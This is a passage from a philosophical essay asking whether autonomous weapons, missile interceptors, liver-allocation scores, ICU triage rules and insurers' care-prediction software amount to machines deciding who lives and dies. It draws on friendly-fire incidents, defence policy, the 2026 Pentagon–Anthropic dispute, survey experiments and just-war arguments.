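On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The British inquiry found that the software had classified the plane as a radar-seeking missile. The plane did not answer the battery's radio query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to act, believed the missile was heading for them, and fired. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18, after the software mistook his plane for a ballistic missile. According to accounts of that incident, the system was in automatic mode when the crew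 readied its launchers without meaning to fire. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted how rarely real targets had appeared. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly planes. An error rate that looks tiny in testing can be dangerous when almost everything in the sky is harmless.

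Friendly pilots were inside the boundary, so it did not help here. A small area makes mistakes less likely only if the crew knows who is there. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has defended automatic interception in space by saying "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Space is enormous, but hardly anybody is in it. The absence of people reassures us, and a boundary is one way to ensure it.

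The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had a minute to decide, the software's classification to go on, and training that encouraged them to trust the system. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, though that would help only if they also had information that didn't come from the software they were checking.

People with more time to decide can make equally bad mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier and was climbing along a commercial route. The ship's computers recorded the climb correctly, but crew members told the captain that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, and he gave the order to fire. American investigators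 blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

We can't tell from these cases whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, since nobody has counted the alarms that each handled correctly under similar conditions. Iran Air 655 undermines the assumption that a human decision is the safe alternative. It doesn't refute the objection to machine decisions in principle, because that objection doesn't depend on humans being more accurate.

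### When the target has a crew

Unlike the other reasons, the remaining one, that the target is an object, addresses the in-principle objection. If the objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, it does not apply to a gun that shoots at a missile with no one aboard, regardless of speed or who started the fight.

But a radar cannot detect whether anyone is inside. The table lists the same speed for a cruise missile and a piloted jet, and a Phalanx applies the same criteria to both. During an exercise in 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American attack plane after locking on to it instead of the target it was towing. Both crew members ejected and survived.

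Suppose an enemy pilot is diving at a ship whose gun is in automatic mode. If the gun fires, a machine has selected and attacked something with a person in it. A critic of autonomous weapons could say that nobody should use automatic mode when piloted aircraft may attack. That is workable when the crew has 160 seconds to respond to a jet, but much less so when the gun has eight. She could say that the gun may fire because the pilot is liable, meaning that by attacking the ship he has lost his right not to be harmed. But a soldier hunted by a drone may also be liable, so the same reasoning would permit many of the weapons she rejects. Or she could accept that the machine's decision counts against firing but say that the sailors' lives matter more.

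Those who rely on the difference between targeting people and targeting objects should ask whether anyone is likely to be in or near the object, as well as what the sensors are looking for. When a gun shoots down an occupied plane, one could say that it targets the plane and that the pilot's death is a side effect. Whether that description is honest is a question about intention, which belongs with double effect. But even if it is honest, the same reasoning would apply to a drone that searches for tanks and, most likely, to the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because they also target objects.

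The pilot is a somewhat easier case legally than the soldiers the ICRC worries about. A pilot in the middle of an attack can hardly surrender before the weapon strikes, and the law protects him only if he bails out of a stricken plane. An automatic gun would therefore need to stop firing once it had disabled the plane, which is an engineering problem rather than an objection in principle.

### Where the rules draw the line

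American policy distinguishes weapons that target objects from weapons that target people. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts weapons that attack "materiel targets" under an operator's supervision, in local defence against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle otherwise. The 2012 version had a similar exemption, which did not cover weapons that selected humans as targets. Neither wording makes it obvious whether the exemption covers attacks on a plane with a pilot.

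The exemption covers the defence of bases and vehicles with people in them, but also of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, so saving lives can't be its only basis. It exempts these defences only from the senior review. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that hunt people, but they need approval and must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, so the exemption may have changed.

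The ICRC, which would ban weapons that target people, has since 2021 proposed conditions for the rest. They include limits on the kinds of target, on how long and how widely the weapon operates, and on its use near civilians, along with human supervision. Comparing these with the American exemption shows which reasons for accepting missile defence each relies on:

| Reason | American exemption from senior review | ICRC conditions |
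|---|---|---|
| The target is an object | Required | Required |
| The use is defensive | Required | Not required |
| The attack is too fast or too large for people to handle | Required | Not required |
| The area is bounded | Partly: the defence is "local", but the weapon may stand elsewhere | Required |
| A human can stop it | Required | Required |

The ICRC's conditions would let an army send autonomous drones against radars deep in enemy territory if it kept to the limits on time, place and civilians. Anyone who accepts missile defence because it is defensive should find these conditions too permissive.

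Campaigners take a position close to the ICRC's. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the others. Before the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in calling for negotiations on such a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). A Phalanx in automatic mode fits the campaigners' definition of an autonomous weapon, so they would regulate it but not ban it.

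The conference ended early on 21 November without the mandate to negotiate a treaty that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the states settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the next two years' work would clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

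The experts will start from elements they agreed in September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), these define lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrict systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch describes no separate rule for defensive systems, so on its account an interceptor would have to pass the same legal test as any other weapon, and over open water it probably could. A draft discussed in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Such wording could allow a crew to supervise a gun without approving each shot.

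During the talks, states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text, and the final version no longer referred to ethical considerations. It therefore does not support objections that would remain even if a machine fully complied with the law.

### The exception offered to the Pentagon

Missile defence was also an exception in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed every lawful use.

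Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in December 2025 Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of Anthropic's proposed contract had allowed missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) gives similar accounts from both sides, but dates the meeting to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile.

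Whatever Amodei said in the meeting, the two sides agree that the company offered an exception. In an interview reported by SecurityWeek, Michael said that Anthropic offered one exception when he raised the hypersonic missile and another when he raised a drone swarm. He rejected negotiating exceptions one at a time because he could not predict everything the military might need in the next 20 years.

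Anthropic's exception is consistent with its public reasons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary oversight does not exist. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His objection depends on current reliability and oversight, so it need not extend to an interceptor in space, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. But Amodei did not mention missile defence in the statement, so he did not explain why Claude would be reliable enough for it. The Patriot cases suggest that the answer should depend on which other aircraft are in the area.

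Michael's complaint about exceptions was fair. A list of them gives no guidance on the next case, and someone who keeps adding to it without naming a common feature can be accused of inconsistency. But the cases he raised do have a common feature. The missile, the swarm and his example of a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers all involve uncrewed objects on their way to kill people. A contract could have permitted that whole class, though it would still not have met the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses.

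According to Rocco's *New Poll* (2026), 75 per cent of Americans want meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force, but the published summary does not separate missile defence from other uses. The poll was prompted by a dispute between the US government and Anthropic. In March 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep Anthropic's products out of defence work. A Californian court struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the second ruling.

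### Has the hard case been defined away?

Some writers need no exception for these systems because their definition of autonomous weapons excludes them. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do not count the Phalanx as an autonomous weapon, even in its automatic mode. They treat it as a sign of what is coming and direct their argument at more sophisticated machines, whose decisions even their makers might not understand.

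States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and Purves and his colleagues can define the term as narrowly as they like. A narrow definition is a problem only if it excludes a machine with the feature they object to. The Phalanx lacks that feature when it fires at a missile with nobody aboard, because it isn't choosing anyone to kill, so leaving it out doesn't weaken their argument. When it fires at a plane with a pilot, however, it does choose someone to kill, however simple its rule. They seem to recognise this, because they add that their arguments would apply to many weapons with less autonomy. They also claim only a pro tanto reason, so they could say that there is a reason against letting the gun fire at the pilot but that the sailors' lives outweigh it.

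Someone who wants an absolute ban on machines deciding to kill can't give that reply. Leaving the Phalanx out of her definition only avoids the question of whether the gun may fire at the diving pilot. She has to answer it, because the gun exists and the attack could happen tomorrow.

### The rockets that nobody intercepts

An interceptor system can help decide who dies even when it fires only at objects with nobody inside. Iron Dome does not engage rockets that its software predicts will land on open ground, which saves interceptors for those that threaten people. If a salvo is larger than the stock of interceptors, somebody has to choose which threatened places to defend, or write a rule for choosing them.

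Suppose ten rockets are coming and the battery has eight interceptors, each certain to hit. Eight rockets are heading for blocks of flats, where each would kill three people on average. Two are heading for farmhouses, where each would kill 0.5 on average. A rule that minimises expected deaths would defend the flats, leaving one expected death. A rule that defended both farmhouses first would leave two blocks of flats undefended, and the expected deaths would be six.

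Whenever interceptors run short, the families in the farmhouses go undefended because they live among fewer people. The enemy fired the rockets, and the system does not attack the families, but its rule still determines who remains in danger. Someone who accepts missile defence because it only destroys objects has not yet explained why a machine may decide whom to leave undefended.

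## Is a machine that allocates scarce care deciding who dies?

A transplant service with too few livers leaves some patients without one, much as an Iron Dome battery with too few interceptors leaves some houses undefended. Software helps choose which patients go without. Hospitals also have scoring systems for rationing intensive care, and insurers use software to predict when a patient's care should end. These systems differ in how much they decide and in whether anyone could call the result a killing.

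### How the liver score ranks two patients

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper on the statistics behind the UK's Transplant Benefit Score, defines the score as one prediction minus another:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the waiting list

Both predictions cover only the next five years. The waiting-list prediction uses facts such as the patient's age, the cause of the liver disease, several blood results, and whether the patient is in hospital or needs kidney support. For patients with liver cancer it also uses the number and size of the tumours.

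Suppose two livers become available, the first from a young donor and the second from an older one. The table gives invented predictions of how many of the next five years each of two patients would live.

| | On the waiting list | With liver 1 | Score for liver 1 | With liver 2 | Score for liver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

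Anna gets the first offer of liver 1, and Ben gets the first offer of liver 2 because a weaker liver would help Anna less. A rule based on urgency would have offered both livers to Anna, and a rule based on survival after the operation would have offered both to Ben. People chose between these rules. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group set up in 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. A year later, it recommended ranking by benefit.

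A surgeon can change little once the ranking exists. The hospital has 45 minutes to answer an offer, and the surgeon decides whether to accept, but only for the patient named in the offer. If she thinks a third patient needs liver 1 more than Anna does, she can't give it to him. She can only turn it down, and the liver is then offered to whoever ranks next.

Doctors have more discretion in two other places. They decide who joins the list, under NHS Blood and Transplant's (2025) published criteria. They also choose the patient when the donor died because the heart stopped, not from brain death. The scheme offers such a liver to the transplant centre for the area, which may give it to anyone on its own list, so the national score does not decide who receives it.

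### Intensive care points and insurers' predictions

The best-known score for intensive care is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Doctors score each of six organ systems, such as the lungs and kidneys, from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. New York State's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic used SOFA to ration ventilators. Patients with up to 7 points came first, those with 8 to 11 came next, and those above 11 came last. A triage officer who was not treating the patient would apply the rule, and staff would score everyone again after 48 and 120 hours.

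A nurse can add up the points on paper, without a computer. An objection to the machine may therefore be an objection to deciding by points, which would also apply to a committee of doctors who followed the liver score exactly.

In insurance, the software's official role is even smaller. nH Predict, made by the American company naviHealth, compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients to predict how long she will need nursing care. UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, says the program guides carers and does not make decisions about coverage. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, the families of two dead patients claim that the company used the predictions to stop paying for care, and that managers pressed employees to keep each stay close to the predicted length. If that is true, the program in effect decided when payment stopped, although a person signed the letter. To judge how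 much such a system decides, we would need to know how often employees depart from its predictions and what happens to them when they do.

### Fixed formulas and learned models

The liver score is both a formula that people wrote and a model that learned from data. Its creators chose the goal and the facts to consider, but took the weight of each fact from records of 4,827 waiting-list registrations and 3,484 transplants between 2006 and 2012. They then fixed the weights, so the formula does not change as new patients arrive.

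NHS Blood and Transplant also describes how much judgement went into the statistics. Few patients are still waiting after two years, because most have received a liver, died or left the list. There was therefore little data on survival over the full five years, and for a planned update the statisticians filled the gap with other registries and clinical knowledge. They also had to make a correction because the sickest patients tended to get transplants and leave the records early, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

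*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to set an AI's priorities. Designers could give it explicit goals, for example 70 per cent weight on urgency and 30 per cent on survival, or train it on earlier decisions by transplant committees. Training avoids an awkward argument over explicit weights, but it can copy the committees' biases. It also makes reform difficult, because the model would not learn to favour a group that past committees neglected.

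The liver score is as easy to check as MELD, even though a computer found its weights. A model trained on committee decisions might give Anna much the same rank without anyone being able to explain how.

### Is ranking someone last killing her?

In Woollard's example, a boulder is already rolling towards Victor when Bob drives past, so Bob only allows Victor's death. Ben's liver disease had also begun before anyone calculated his score, so offering liver 1 to Anna doesn't kill him.

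Whether the hospital lets Ben die is less clear. If it threw away a usable liver while he was waiting, it would let him die and would owe his family an explanation. When it gives the liver to Anna, it saves one person because it can't save two. Ben can complain only if the ranking was unfair.

German prosecutors charged a transplant surgeon in Göttingen with attempted manslaughter after he reported false data that moved his own patients up the liver waiting list. They argued that he had endangered the people his patients overtook. A court acquitted him in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal two years later. Even someone who deliberately manipulates a ranking is therefore hard to convict of trying to kill the people further down.

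People debating weapons often treat the claim that machines should never *kill* as if it meant the same as the claim that machines should never decide *who lives and who dies*. A critic can accept the liver score while holding the first claim, but it conflicts with the second unless she can show that the decision belongs to the people who chose the formula.

The insurance case is not killing either, but it is harder to defend than the ranking. When an insurer stops paying for a nursing home, no other patient gets the bed as a result, so the insurer can't say that it had to choose between two people. The insurer also promised to pay for necessary care, while the transplant service made Ben no such promise. Refusing help that it owes may be a serious wrong even though the patient's illness causes the death.

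### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

Suppose Carl is on a hospital's last ventilator and has a 20 per cent chance of surviving. Dana arrives with a 70 per cent chance if she gets the ventilator, and neither will live without it. Across 1,000 such pairs, leaving the ventilator with the first patient would save about 200 people, and moving it to the second would save about 700. This is partly why New York's scoring was repeated after 48 and 120 hours, when a patient who was not improving could lose the ventilator.

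Disconnecting Carl looks more like killing than ranking Ben second does, because somebody has to act and Carl dies soon afterwards. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that it matters who was providing the help. Someone who withdraws aid she has been providing, and that the patient still depends on, lets him die, whereas a stranger who breaks in and switches off his ventilator kills him. The hospital supplied Carl's ventilator and keeps it running, so on this view the hospital lets him die when it takes the ventilator back.

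The answer changes if Carl lives with a disability and brought his own ventilator from home. Taking it would then be much closer to killing him. New York's guidelines applied the same scoring to long-term ventilator users if they entered an acute hospital, and disability groups protested. The SOFA score doesn't depend on who owns the ventilator, so a system that uses it will treat both cases alike unless someone adds a rule about ownership. A Phalanx has the same weakness, because it can't detect whether the plane it fires on has a pilot on board.

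Doctors and lawmakers disagree about the ordinary case too. The British Medical Association said in 2020 that there is no ethically significant difference between withholding life-sustaining treatment and withdrawing it when the clinical facts are the same. Germany's parliament took the opposite view in 2022 and forbade doctors to withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another with better chances. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2025, but only because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

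Anyone who accepts triage scores but holds that machines must not kill has to decide whether staff may remove a patient's ventilator because of a score. If they forbid it, the system can assign ventilators but never withdraw them, and in the example about 500 more people would die for every thousand pairs. If they allow it, their rule against machines killing depends on McMahan's distinction or something like it.

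### Experiments on ending life support

People seem to mind more when a machine ends treatment than when it continues it. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 people. In the basic story, set in 2051, a patient has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake. A human or robot doctor either turns off the patient's life support or keeps it on. Participants rated their moral approval of the decision from 1 to 7.

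The table shows how much more they approved of the human's decision than of the robot's.

| Experiment | People | Gap when the doctor ends support | Gap when the doctor continues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 628 | 0.76 | None |
| Czech speakers | 301 | 0.52 | None |
| Conscious patient who asks to die | 830 in all | 0.29, could be chance | Not tested |
| Doctors known to be highly competent | 1,089 in all | 0.15, could be chance | 0.47 |

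Giving the machine a smaller role did not remove the effect. In another experiment, with 1,154 people, a senior doctor or an AI recommended a decision and a junior doctor or a robot carried it out. Approval for ending support was highest with two humans and 0.63 points lower with two machines. Approval for continuing support did not depend on who took part.

When a conscious patient asked to come off a respirator, participants did not reliably judge a human and a robot doctor differently. They did prefer a human when the doctor never started treatment, gave a painkiller that proved fatal, or sedated the patient so that he died. According to the paper's abstract, the gap also disappeared for a lethal injection, but the results don't support this. The gap for the respirator was not clearly smaller than the others, so the experiment is weak evidence that consent makes machines acceptable. When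 participants read that the doctor was highly competent, the gap appeared for the decision to continue treatment instead of the decision to stop it. Laakasuo and colleagues call all their studies exploratory because none of their hypotheses held up consistently.

The competence result and a final experiment with 1,097 people, in which only an AI decided, both suggest that part of the objection depends on circumstances that could change. In the final experiment, approval was 0.21 points higher when the AI could explain its method, and it also rose with the AI's accuracy. An AI that could not explain its method had to be about 12 percentage points more accurate to get the same approval as one that could.

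Nobody else needed Andy's ventilator in these stories, so they are about ending treatment that may be futile, not about reallocating a ventilator. A machine that took Carl's ventilator for Dana would be both ending care and trading one life against another, and people dislike machines doing either.

### Experiments on allocation

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked people to imagine being the patient in two or three short stories. The final sample was 478 North Americans. Some stories were about diagnosis. In the others, a health professional or an AI app decided whether the patient would receive a scarce treatment, either a kidney or a ventilator. The table gives the average ratings for the treatment stories.

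| Rating | Human grants | AI grants | Human refuses | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decider (1–7) | 4.92 | 4.28 | 4.61 | 3.66 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.14 | 3.23 | 2.70 |
| Treated with dignity and respect (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Treated as an object (1–5) | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

People thought the AI was a less appropriate decider than the human, even when the AI gave them the kidney. They also felt more like an object when an AI granted the treatment than when a human refused it. But for dignity and respect, the result mattered more than who decided, and the small differences between human and AI deciders could have been due to chance. One participant whose story had a human decider complained of being "treated as a number in an equation".

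The gap in appropriateness was 0.64 points when the patient got the treatment and 0.95 when the patient did not. This fits the life-support experiments, in which people objected more to the machine when it made the harsher decision. But the difference between the two gaps is within the margin of error, so these stories alone don't show that people mind refusals by AI more than approvals.

British opinion looked more favourable when researchers left out the comparison with a human. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 people in the UK, and 69.2 per cent found AI acceptable in liver allocation, while 84.3 per cent found it acceptable in medicine generally. Most expected AI to be less biased than humans (82 per cent) and more consistent (89 per cent). But 73.3 per cent thought it less likely to consider the details of individual cases, and 61.6 per cent agreed that it would dehumanise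 healthcare.

These people accepted AI as part of the process, but 87.2 per cent wanted a transplant committee to be able to override it. This is consistent with Rutgers' finding that few Americans would give AI the final say on medical priority. It also means that the British public may want more human discretion than the present liver scheme gives, because surgeons can refuse a liver they are offered but cannot redirect it to another patient.

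In the same survey, 10.5 per cent said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI allocated livers. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that a fall in donations of that size would be a serious harm, though some of these people might not have donated anyway. If donations did fall that much, a more accurate allocation system could still save fewer lives.

### Laws that let a machine approve but not refuse

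California law makes a distinction much like the one in the life-support experiments. Senate Bill 1120, which the governor signed in September 2024, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that judgement after considering the patient's history and circumstances, and the software may not rely solely on data about groups.

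The ban does not cover approvals. Another sentence of the act says that only clinicians may determine medical necessity, which could cover approvals if a court read it strictly, but the act's purpose is clearly to control refusals. Before the act, California required a clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds but let other staff approve requests. So the different treatment of refusals and approvals did not begin as a rule about machines.

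Other states followed in 2025, with rules of different strength:

| State | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Texas | Insurers' reviewers may not use automated systems to make a refusal, even in part |
| Maryland | AI may not deny, delay or modify care, or replace the clinician's role |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each refusal personally and use independent judgement |

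Nebraska's wording would allow a refusal that rests mostly on software, provided that something else contributed. Texas's would not.

Federal rules are similar for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. In February 2024 the agency that runs it told private Medicare insurers that a predicted length of stay could assist a decision but could not by itself justify ending care. The agency also designed a pilot called WISeR, to begin in January 2026, in which technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments in six states. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, so they gain from recommending more refusals.

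Requiring a person's signature achieves little if that person doesn't review the case. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system handled routine claims after patients had received treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. California's rule that the clinician consider the patient's own records is meant to prevent reviews of this kind.

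In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims in the lawsuit over nH Predict because Medicare law overrode them. He let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead because UnitedHealth's documents told members that medical staff would make the decisions. The families say that patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals against the insurer's refusals but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Even if both figures are right, they don't show that 90 per cent of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

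There is good reason to treat refusals and approvals differently. A mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can deprive a sick person of care and profit the insurer. Applied to weapons, the same principle would let software call off a strike but not order one. Someone who supports the insurance laws and opposes autonomous weapons is therefore consistent on this point, since both positions let a machine spare people but not harm them.

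The principle can't work for livers, however. Approving Anna for liver 1 means refusing it to everyone else who needs it, so a transplant service can't let the software approve patients without also letting it refuse them. The service would have to keep the software out of the ranking altogether or accept that the software turns people down.

### When an equal rule is unfair

The best defence of allocation by score is that doctors' discretion was never as humane as it sounds. Before 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centres according to where the donor was, and each centre chose among its own patients by need, so a patient's chances could depend on where she lived. The score applies the same weights to everyone in the country, and fatigue or a patient's charm can't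 affect it. After the score was introduced, death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups and short-term deaths on the list fell.

A published formula also makes unfairness easier to find. Few people could have discovered that dozens of doctors, each using private judgement, were slightly too reluctant to choose a certain kind of patient. Critics of the liver score could point to the exact features they objected to, such as the five-year limit.

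Suppose Ella, who is 25, would live four more years without a transplant and 40 with one. Frank, who is 62, would live one year without and ten with. The transplant would give Ella 36 extra years and Frank nine. But the score counts only the first five years, so Ella gets 5 − 4 = 1 and Frank gets 5 − 1 = 4. The formula applies the same rule to both patients but favours Frank. The website agediscrimination.info reported in 2023 that younger patients had always waited longer for a liver and that the gap was widening. A longer limit would help Ella, but it would rely on predictions backed by even less data.

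Equal treatment also fails when the formula predicts badly for one group. NHS Blood and Transplant records concern about how few named offers went to patients with liver cancer, and its statisticians ran 14 simulations to test possible changes. Research during the Covid pandemic found a similar problem with SOFA, which overestimated the risk of death for Black patients. A hospital that applied the score identically to everyone would have placed some Black patients further down the queue than their real chances justified.

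People also have to agree on which facts belong in the score. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, 76.5 per cent of respondents would give priority to patients predicted to drink less alcohol, but only 24.7 per cent would use predicted criminality. A score that used both would be consistent, but most of these respondents would think it unjust to some patients.

The weakest defence of insurers' software is that it is fair between patients. If patients with a certain fracture need 17 days of nursing care on average and half of them need longer, an insurer that stops paying for everybody on day 17 treats them all alike but stops paying too early for half of them. The care they lose doesn't go to anyone else. The rule would be fairer if a clinician could extend the stay of a patient who was not ready to go home, but that would bring back some of the discretion that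 the software was supposed to replace.

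## Do the arguments against autonomous weapons also rule out the other machines?

Dombrovszki examined five objections to autonomous weapons and thinks four are too broad because they would also rule out other machines. The worry that a well-armed country will start more wars applies to any new military technology. Worries about hacking, mistaken identity and deaths that nobody is held responsible for apply to driverless cars too. A car in a busy city has to follow a police officer's hand signals and allow for drivers who ignore the rules, and he doubts that this is easier than telling a uniformed soldier from a civilian. Only the fifth objection, the right-reasons argument, comes from philosophers who set out to condemn the weapons without condemning the cars.

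Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, list that argument among the main objections that better technology would not remove, along with the responsibility gap and the charge that a machine's attack disrespects its target. Each rests on a few premises, so we can check whether those premises are also true of a car, a missile interceptor or a liver score.

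### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, start from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. In that tradition a government needs a just cause, such as defending its territory, and must fight because of that cause instead of using it as a pretext. Purves and colleagues think the same demand applies to each soldier who decides to kill. Their argument runs:

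1. Whoever decides whether a person lives or dies must act on the moral reasons that justify the decision.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whether people live or die.
3. The weapon cannot act on moral reasons, because that takes beliefs and desires, or at least the capacity to see something as a reason.
4. There is therefore a moral reason not to let the weapon decide, even if it chooses targets as well as a human would.

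Purves and colleagues support the first premise with a story. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he never treats the harm an act will do as a reason against it. He kills scores of enemy soldiers, spares civilians and uses no more force than the rules allow. Purves and colleagues expect us to find it troubling to send such a man to war, and argue that a machine should trouble us in the same way. Some sociopaths do slip into real armies, but a policy of recruiting large numbers of them would be much worse, and a programme of autonomous weapons resembles that policy.

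Some of our unease about the sociopath may not apply to the machine. He obeys the rules in the story, but it is hard not to wonder what he would do when nobody was watching. We have less reason to suspect a well-tested machine with no desires.

Purves and colleagues also consider an imaginary landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, so it doesn't choose anyone and their argument doesn't apply. The imaginary mine chooses without moral reasons, so they object to it even though it spares civilians. They accept this odd result, but add that sparing the civilians may matter more than the objection. Because they object to the machine's choosing, their argument could also apply to machines that nobody built to kill.

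### Two replies about cars

None of the four steps is specific to war. A car that swerves towards a cyclist to avoid a pedestrian doesn't act for moral reasons either. Purves and colleagues reply that cars have a peaceful purpose and face lethal choices only rarely, while a weapon would make such choices continually.

Dombrovszki answers the objection about frequency by saying that soldiers are legitimate targets, so a fair count would include only the civilians whom weapons kill by accident. By that count, autonomous weapons are much closer to cars. He adds that Purves and colleagues would have to say how many lethal decisions a machine may make in its lifetime. He suspects that the objection to the weapons' purpose comes simply from a dislike of things designed to kill. He argues that in a just war an army could use autonomous weapons to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner, and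 that in an unjust war no weapon is legitimate.

His way of counting misses the point of the story. The sociopath kills only legitimate targets, and Purves and colleagues still expect us to be troubled by him, so the deaths of soldiers count. The demand for a number is fairer. How often a machine makes lethal choices affects how much wrong it does, but on their view even one such choice is wrong if it is made without moral reasons.

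The two replies both work for the car, but they come apart for other machines:

| Machine | Peaceful purpose? | Lethal choices rare? |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's gun | No | Yes, because its usual targets have nobody aboard |
| Liver score | Yes | No, because every ranking affects who may die waiting |
| Drone that hunts soldiers | No | No |

If a machine must have both features to be exempt from the argument, the argument rules out the liver score as well as the drone. It also rules out the ship's gun if that gun ever fires at a piloted plane. If one feature is enough, the liver score and the ship's gun are exempt, but so is an automatic border gun that shoots one intruder every ten years, and few critics of autonomous weapons would want to exempt that.

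Purves and colleagues do not rely only on these replies. They want a high bar for any AI that makes grave moral decisions, and write that "it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar". Their position is consistent because they are willing to raise the same objection to cars. The objection is pro tanto, so other considerations can outweigh it. Safer roads could justify self-driving cars, and Purves and colleagues grant that autonomous weapons could also be justified if they did significantly better than human soldiers. Dombrovszki's charge of bias therefore does not fit their final position, though it does fit someone who uses their argument to reject autonomous weapons absolutely while accepting self-driving cars.

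### Whose reasons count?

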